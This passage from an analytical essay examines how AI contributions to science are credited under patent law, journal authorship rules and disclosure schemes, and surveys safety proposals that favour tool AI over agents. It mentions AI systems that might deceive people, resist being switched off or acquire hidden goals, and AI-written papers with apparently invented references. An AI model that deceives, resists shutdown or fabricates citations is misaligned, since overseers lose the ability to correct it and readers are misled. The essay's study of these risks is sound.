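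The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew that approach. The USPTO now reasons that the Pannu factors only determine whether people are joint inventors, and software cannot be a joint inventor because it is not a person. When one person works with AI, the only question is whether that person conceived the invention, which means forming a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete, working invention. The idea must be a particular solution rather than a general goal or research plan, and it must be settled enough that someone with ordinary skill could build it without extensive research.

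The guidance treats every AI system as an instrument, however sophisticated, even if it generates ideas. AlphaFold, Robin and a future system that ran a whole research programme would all be in the same class as laboratory equipment. But owning or operating an instrument doesn't make someone an inventor, so a system's autonomy still matters indirectly, because the more of the solution it works out, the less is left for a person to conceive.

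If the microbiologist thinks of a molecule with a particular side chain that should jam the bacterial pump, and uses software to check the fit, she has conceived the molecule. If she instead asks an agent for any compound that restores the drug's effect, and it returns a structure and a recipe, she had only a goal before it answered. Crowell & Moring's *AI And Inventorship In The U.S.* (2026) uses a similar pair of cases and advises businesses not to assume that running the tool makes someone an inventor in the second case.

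But she does have a definite idea once she has read the answer. The guidance allows inventors to use the "services, ideas, and aid of others", but it does not explain what happens when software supplies the whole idea. Dickinson Wright's *Using AI To Innovate* (2026) still treated this as an open question that December.

The USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so few applications are likely to fail there on this point. Rich and Borella (2025) expect the serious tests to come in court, when a competitor attacks an existing patent. According to a legal alert by the firm Nixon Peabody, summarised in 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), courts do not have to follow the USPTO's guidance, and a single claim without a human inventor might invalidate the whole patent, including the claims that people did conceive.

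The firm advises keeping prompts that show what the person contributed. A request to search the gene data of certain cancer patients for genes that meet stated conditions is useful evidence, but a request to find possible treatments in all cancer gene data is not, unless a person then does creative selection or testing. The patent test therefore depends on tracing an idea to the person or AI that conceived it, which is hard when the two have exchanged drafts for weeks.

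### Authorship and accountability

Most journals have adopted rules based on accountability rather than a similar test of who contributed the ideas. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals, says AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. They also cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement.

ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, sets four criteria, and an author must meet all of them:

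- a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
- drafting the paper or reviewing it critically;
- final approval of the published version;
- agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that questions about its accuracy or integrity are investigated and resolved.

The AI Scientist arguably meets the first two, since it designs experiments, analyses the results and writes the paper. It fails the last, and so would a much better system. If someone later questioned one of its papers, the system could produce an explanation, but nobody could penalise it for fabricating data. An editor can therefore apply the rule easily, without working out how autonomous the software was or whether it reasoned well.

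Levy (2025), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, accepts that AI systems cannot be answerable for a paper but denies that an author has to be. The objection has some force for large collaborations. Journals list a statistician as an author of a surgical trial even though she may be unable to defend the surgery. ICMJE's wording partly answers the objection, because it requires her to make sure that someone investigates a problem, not to know the answer herself. Today's software cannot take on that duty, but a person can, even for work she doesn't fully understand.

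Excluding AI from the author list doesn't tell readers what the AI did. ICMJE added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, people should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. A statement such as "We used an LLM for data analysis" satisfies that wording whether the model drew one chart or decided which hypothesis the data supported.

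### The Agents4Science checklist

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required AI to be the main author of every paper and allowed people to be co-authors. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that authors had to grade AI's involvement separately for four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiment, analysing the results, and writing. Category A meant that people did at least 95 per cent of a stage, B that they did 50 to 95 per cent, C that AI did 50 to 95 per cent, and D that AI did at least 95 per cent.

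The conference received 253 complete submissions. Three LLMs reviewed each one, human experts also assessed the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

| Reported AI involvement | Submitted papers | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Category D at all four stages | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Category C or D at all four stages | 56.7% | 55.3% |

The first row is weak evidence that better papers had more human involvement, which is how Bianchi and colleagues read it. The 14.9 per cent is about seven papers, and we would expect about 11 if acceptance were unrelated to AI involvement, so chance could easily explain the gap. The share of papers with mostly AI work at every stage hardly changed. Whether a human expert saw a paper also depended on its LLM scores, and the three LLM reviewers differed greatly. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave an average of 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave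 4.23.

People had more input in the hypothesis and design, and left more of the analysis and writing to AI. OpenAI described a similar division of labour between its own researchers and AI. The conference's authors complained that the models' claims were overstated and that the models were poor at proposing experiments beyond the templates they had been given. An automated search flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in about 56 per cent of submissions, although the search may have missed papers that exist.

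Authors filled in the categories themselves, and it's unclear what 95 per cent of a hypothesis means. Researchers submitting to a conference for AI-led work also had a reason to report more AI involvement, while those submitting to an ordinary journal have a reason to report less. Even so, a reader learns far more from four letters than from a statement that AI was used. Bianchi and colleagues recommend a similar checklist for journals.

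### Credit by level

In *Credit Where Credit Is Due* (2026), Caparelli Piochi proposes a four-level taxonomy that would turn such disclosures into different kinds of credit. He objects that current policies treat a grammar check and an autonomous hypothesis generator alike, and that researchers often disclose neither. He cites a survey of 416 researchers in which the rate of AI use in manuscripts was 37 per cent and the rate of disclosure was 14 per cent.

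| Level | What the AI contributes | Credit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: tool | Calculations that people specify | Citation or a mention in the methods | AlphaFold |
| 2: assistant | Options for people to choose from | Acknowledgement with details of the model | An LLM used for brainstorming |
| 3: collaborator | Hypotheses and experimental designs, which people validate | A structured statement of the AI's contribution | AI co-scientists |
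| 4: autonomous discoverer | The core findings, from research it conducts end to end | A mandatory AI contributor section and a statement of human accountability | Autonomous laboratories |

AI would not be an author at any level. At levels 3 and 4, named people would take responsibility for specific parts of the work. Caparelli Piochi considers the boundary between levels 2 and 3 the important one because the software starts to supply substantive ideas at level 3.

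That boundary is also hard to locate. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) lists ChatGPT Deep Research as an assistant, but notes that it already does some of an agent's work and that assistants and agents lie on a continuum. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025) adds a role missing from the four levels, the evaluator, which judges the work of others. The LLM reviewers at Agents4Science had that role, influencing which papers appeared without contributing ideas to them.

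Caparelli Piochi also assumes that autonomy, intellectual contribution and the opacity of the system's reasoning increase together. AlphaFold is an exception, because it has no autonomy but its internal calculations are very hard to interpret. Autonomous laboratories don't fit level 4 well. A-Lab, for example, chose its own recipes, but people set the rules for its targets and had to work out what it had made.

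His treatment of opaque systems is more persuasive. If nobody can explain how a model reached a finding, *Credit Where Credit Is Due* holds a paper's authors responsible for the tests they used to validate the finding and for deciding to publish it. A-Lab's team would then have to defend how it identified the powders, but would not have to explain every choice of recipe.

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, the most prominent award for AI in science, fits this approach. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of it for building AlphaFold, a predictor, and the software received no separate credit. David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins. Caparelli Piochi would also credit the builders if an autonomous system solved a major problem, and compares them to physicists who win prizes for discoveries made with a telescope or detector they built. The comparison is weaker for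 an autonomous system than for AlphaFold, because an autonomous system, unlike a telescope, proposes what to look for.

King would give the AI system substantive credit if it generated the essential hypothesis, designed the decisive test and produced the central interpretation, and if the discovery would probably not have happened without it. Co-Scientist's explanation of how pieces of DNA spread between bacteria would fail the last condition, because the researchers had already found the answer. King's test also requires a detailed record of prompts, outputs and human interventions, which is missing in the dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery. King would treat legal responsibility separately.

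*LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) suggests a less demanding scheme called CRediT-AIR. Many journals already use CRediT, a standard list of contributor roles such as software and conceptualisation. CRediT-AIR would list the extent and autonomy of AI involvement in each role next to the human contributors. With separate entries for each role, nobody would have to choose one level for a system that wrote all the code but none of the hypotheses.

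### The case for tool AI

Safety researchers were arguing about tools and agents before LLMs existed. They worry that a capable system might deceive people or resist being switched off in order to reach its goal. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* that developers could avoid much of this danger by building tools instead of agents.

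His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can take it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky generalised this to two programs that start with the same calculation, finding the action A that should maximise some quantity P, given the data D:

A* = argmax E[P | A, D]

The agent then carries out A*, while the tool shows A* to a person, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. According to Karnofsky, the tool has no reason to trick anyone, because it only reports what would raise P and doesn't try to raise it.

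This depends on the person actually making a decision. If automation bias leads people to approve every recommendation, A* happens either way, even though the software has no aims of its own.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools. The argument is partly economic, since tools have to wait for people. If an experiment takes an hour and approval takes another three, a laboratory that requires approval runs six experiments a day and one that doesn't runs 24. Even if the second laboratory's choices were good only half as often, it would still run twice as many good experiments.

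Gwern also argues that making choices improves a system's thinking. An agent can decide which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which program to call. PaperQA2 is a small example, since it became less accurate when its builders stopped it from choosing its next search. Active-learning microscopes also gain by choosing where to measure. But these choices are different from the ones Karnofsky worried about. PaperQA2 can choose its own searches and still leave every decision about the laboratory to people, so a developer could get some of the benefit without letting the software act on the world.

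Evidence from whole research projects is less favourable to Gwern's argument so far. The agents in the shadow evaluations did the engineering well, but they chose small experiments and gave up on good ideas too early. His argument holds in science only if the gains from speed and freedom outweigh such errors, which may well happen as models improve. Laboratories that voluntarily used only tools would then fall behind. That is a reason to doubt voluntary restraint, but it doesn't show that agents are safe.

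### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI. They divide agency into intelligence, the means to act, and the pursuit of goals. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and could act only by answering questions.

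The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories instead of relying on the best one. The system could help researchers, or it could check an agent's plans by estimating the chance of harm:

P(harm | action, D) = Σ P(harm | action, T) × P(T | D)

Suppose an agent wants to raise the dose of a pump blocker. The leading theory, with a probability of 0.9, gives a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous reaction. A rival theory, with a probability of 0.1, gives 30 per cent. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.039, or 3.9 per cent. If the limit were 2 per cent, the check would block the experiment, although it would have passed under the leading theory alone.

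Scientist AI would therefore be nearly the opposite of many systems called AI scientists. It would form hypotheses and lower their probabilities when evidence counted against them, which is most of scientific reasoning under the working definition. People would run the tests and decide what to do. The agents in the trace study, by contrast, pursued goals over many steps and often left their hypotheses unchanged.

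Bengio and colleagues described a plan but had not built the full system. The plan assumes that training a model to predict accurately won't also give it hidden goals. It also depends on users not turning the model into an agent. They could do so by adding a scaffold that repeatedly queries the model for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that action and feeds back the result. The Virtual Lab was similarly an agent with AlphaFold inside it.

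### Permitting narrow systems

Lawmakers can't inspect a system's goals, so a policy needs a line based on something they can measure. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes one in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems with all three would face the strictest rules, and those with one or two would face lighter ones. He would also cap computation at 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it.

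AlphaFold would remain legal because, although it is very capable, it answers one kind of question and takes no actions. Its training also used a tiny fraction of the proposed limit. A general model trained above that limit would be prohibited even if a laboratory wanted it only to summarise papers.

The cap applies to a model before anyone knows how people will use it. This avoids classifying each deployment, but it relies on computing power being a good guide to danger. Several permitted models joined by a scaffold might do what one forbidden model could. Narrow systems can also be dangerous, for example if they design toxins, so an exemption for narrow AI would need separate rules for such uses.

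Hosseini (2026), in *Does science need autonomous AI?*, opposes autonomous research systems for broader reasons. He doubts they save money after supervision costs, and expects their results to be hard to evaluate or trust. He wants "AI in the loop", where software checks and strengthens research that people do. Such checking helps little if the researcher doesn't act on it, as happened in the shadow evaluations.

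### The same systems under different tests

The entries below come from applying each published test to how the four systems work. None of them could be an author under the ICMJE and COPE rules.

| System | US patent guidance | Caparelli Piochi's credit levels | Does it pursue a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Instrument | Tool | No |
| Event-driven microscope | Instrument | Probably tool | Only in a narrow sense: it changes speed by a fixed rule |
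| Robin | Instrument | Collaborator | Yes, over several rounds, but people carry out the experiments |
| Scientist AI, if built | Instrument | Collaborator, if researchers use its theories | No, by design |

Scientist AI is the clearest case of a system whose class depends on the definition used. Karnofsky would call it a tool because it reports and does not act, while Caparelli Piochi would call it a collaborator because it supplies hypotheses. Even the safety proposals would differ on Robin. It shows its proposed experiments to people who can refuse them, as Karnofsky's tool would, but it also works towards finding a treatment, which Bengio and colleagues would count as pursuing a goal.

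Researchers already have to choose between these descriptions. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) presents a system that automates parts of the research process. Its builders used a development version to extend a method for training neural networks, then checked and edited the manuscript. They submitted it as the work of human researchers "using The Agentic Scientist as a tool", and the ALIFE 2026 conference accepted it. That description is accurate under the journals' test because the researchers remain responsible for every claim, even though the software is designed to be an agent.

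How a company describes its AI's role can have legal consequences. A company might tell reporters that its AI made a discovery with no human help, but tell the USPTO that one of its chemists conceived the same invention. A competitor challenging the patent could then cite the company's publicity as evidence that no person conceived the invention.
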